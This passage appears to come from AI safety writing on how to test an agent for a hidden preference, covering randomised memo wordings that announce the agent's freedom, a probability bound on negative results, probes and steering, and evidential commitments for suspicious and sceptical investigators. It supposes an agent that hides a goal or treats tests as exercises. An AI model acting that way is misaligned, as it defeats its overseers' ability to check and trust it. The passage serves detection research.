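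Searching an agent for a preference it hasn't yet formed can't show whether it will form one, because people who expect it to and people who don't both predict that the search will find nothing. The investigator can still run a copy of the agent on memos that announce its freedom in different words. Suppose someone who expects the preference to form claims that at least one wording in twenty would lead the agent to choose B. If the investigator tries 200 wordings chosen at random and the agent never chooses B, that claim is almost certainly wrong for wordings of that kind, since if it were true the chance of this result would be at most 0.95²⁰⁰, or less than 1 in 20,000. This is largely a behavioural test, and the agent might treat the memos as an exercise. Internal evidence could help show whether it did, and whether its reasoning came close to choosing B.

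Before the search, someone who suspects that a model has such a goal should say what kind of goal it is, where it should show up, and how often the chosen method finds goals of that kind. They should also say how far a negative result would lower their estimate that the goal exists. If they expect the method to find only 20% of such goals, they can reasonably give a negative result little weight. But then the company has little reason to pay for the search, unless false positives are rare enough to make a positive result useful.

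A sceptic also has to commit to what evidence would change his mind. Barnett and colleagues ask for specific evidence of hidden motives, but how specific it must be is open to dispute. Suppose a probe with a good record on other agents indicates a strong preference for B, a second method with different weaknesses gives the same result, and steering changes the agent's invoice decisions as the reading predicts. If the sceptic still calls the worry implausible because the agent has never signed anything with B, no evidence available before the first signature could change his mind.
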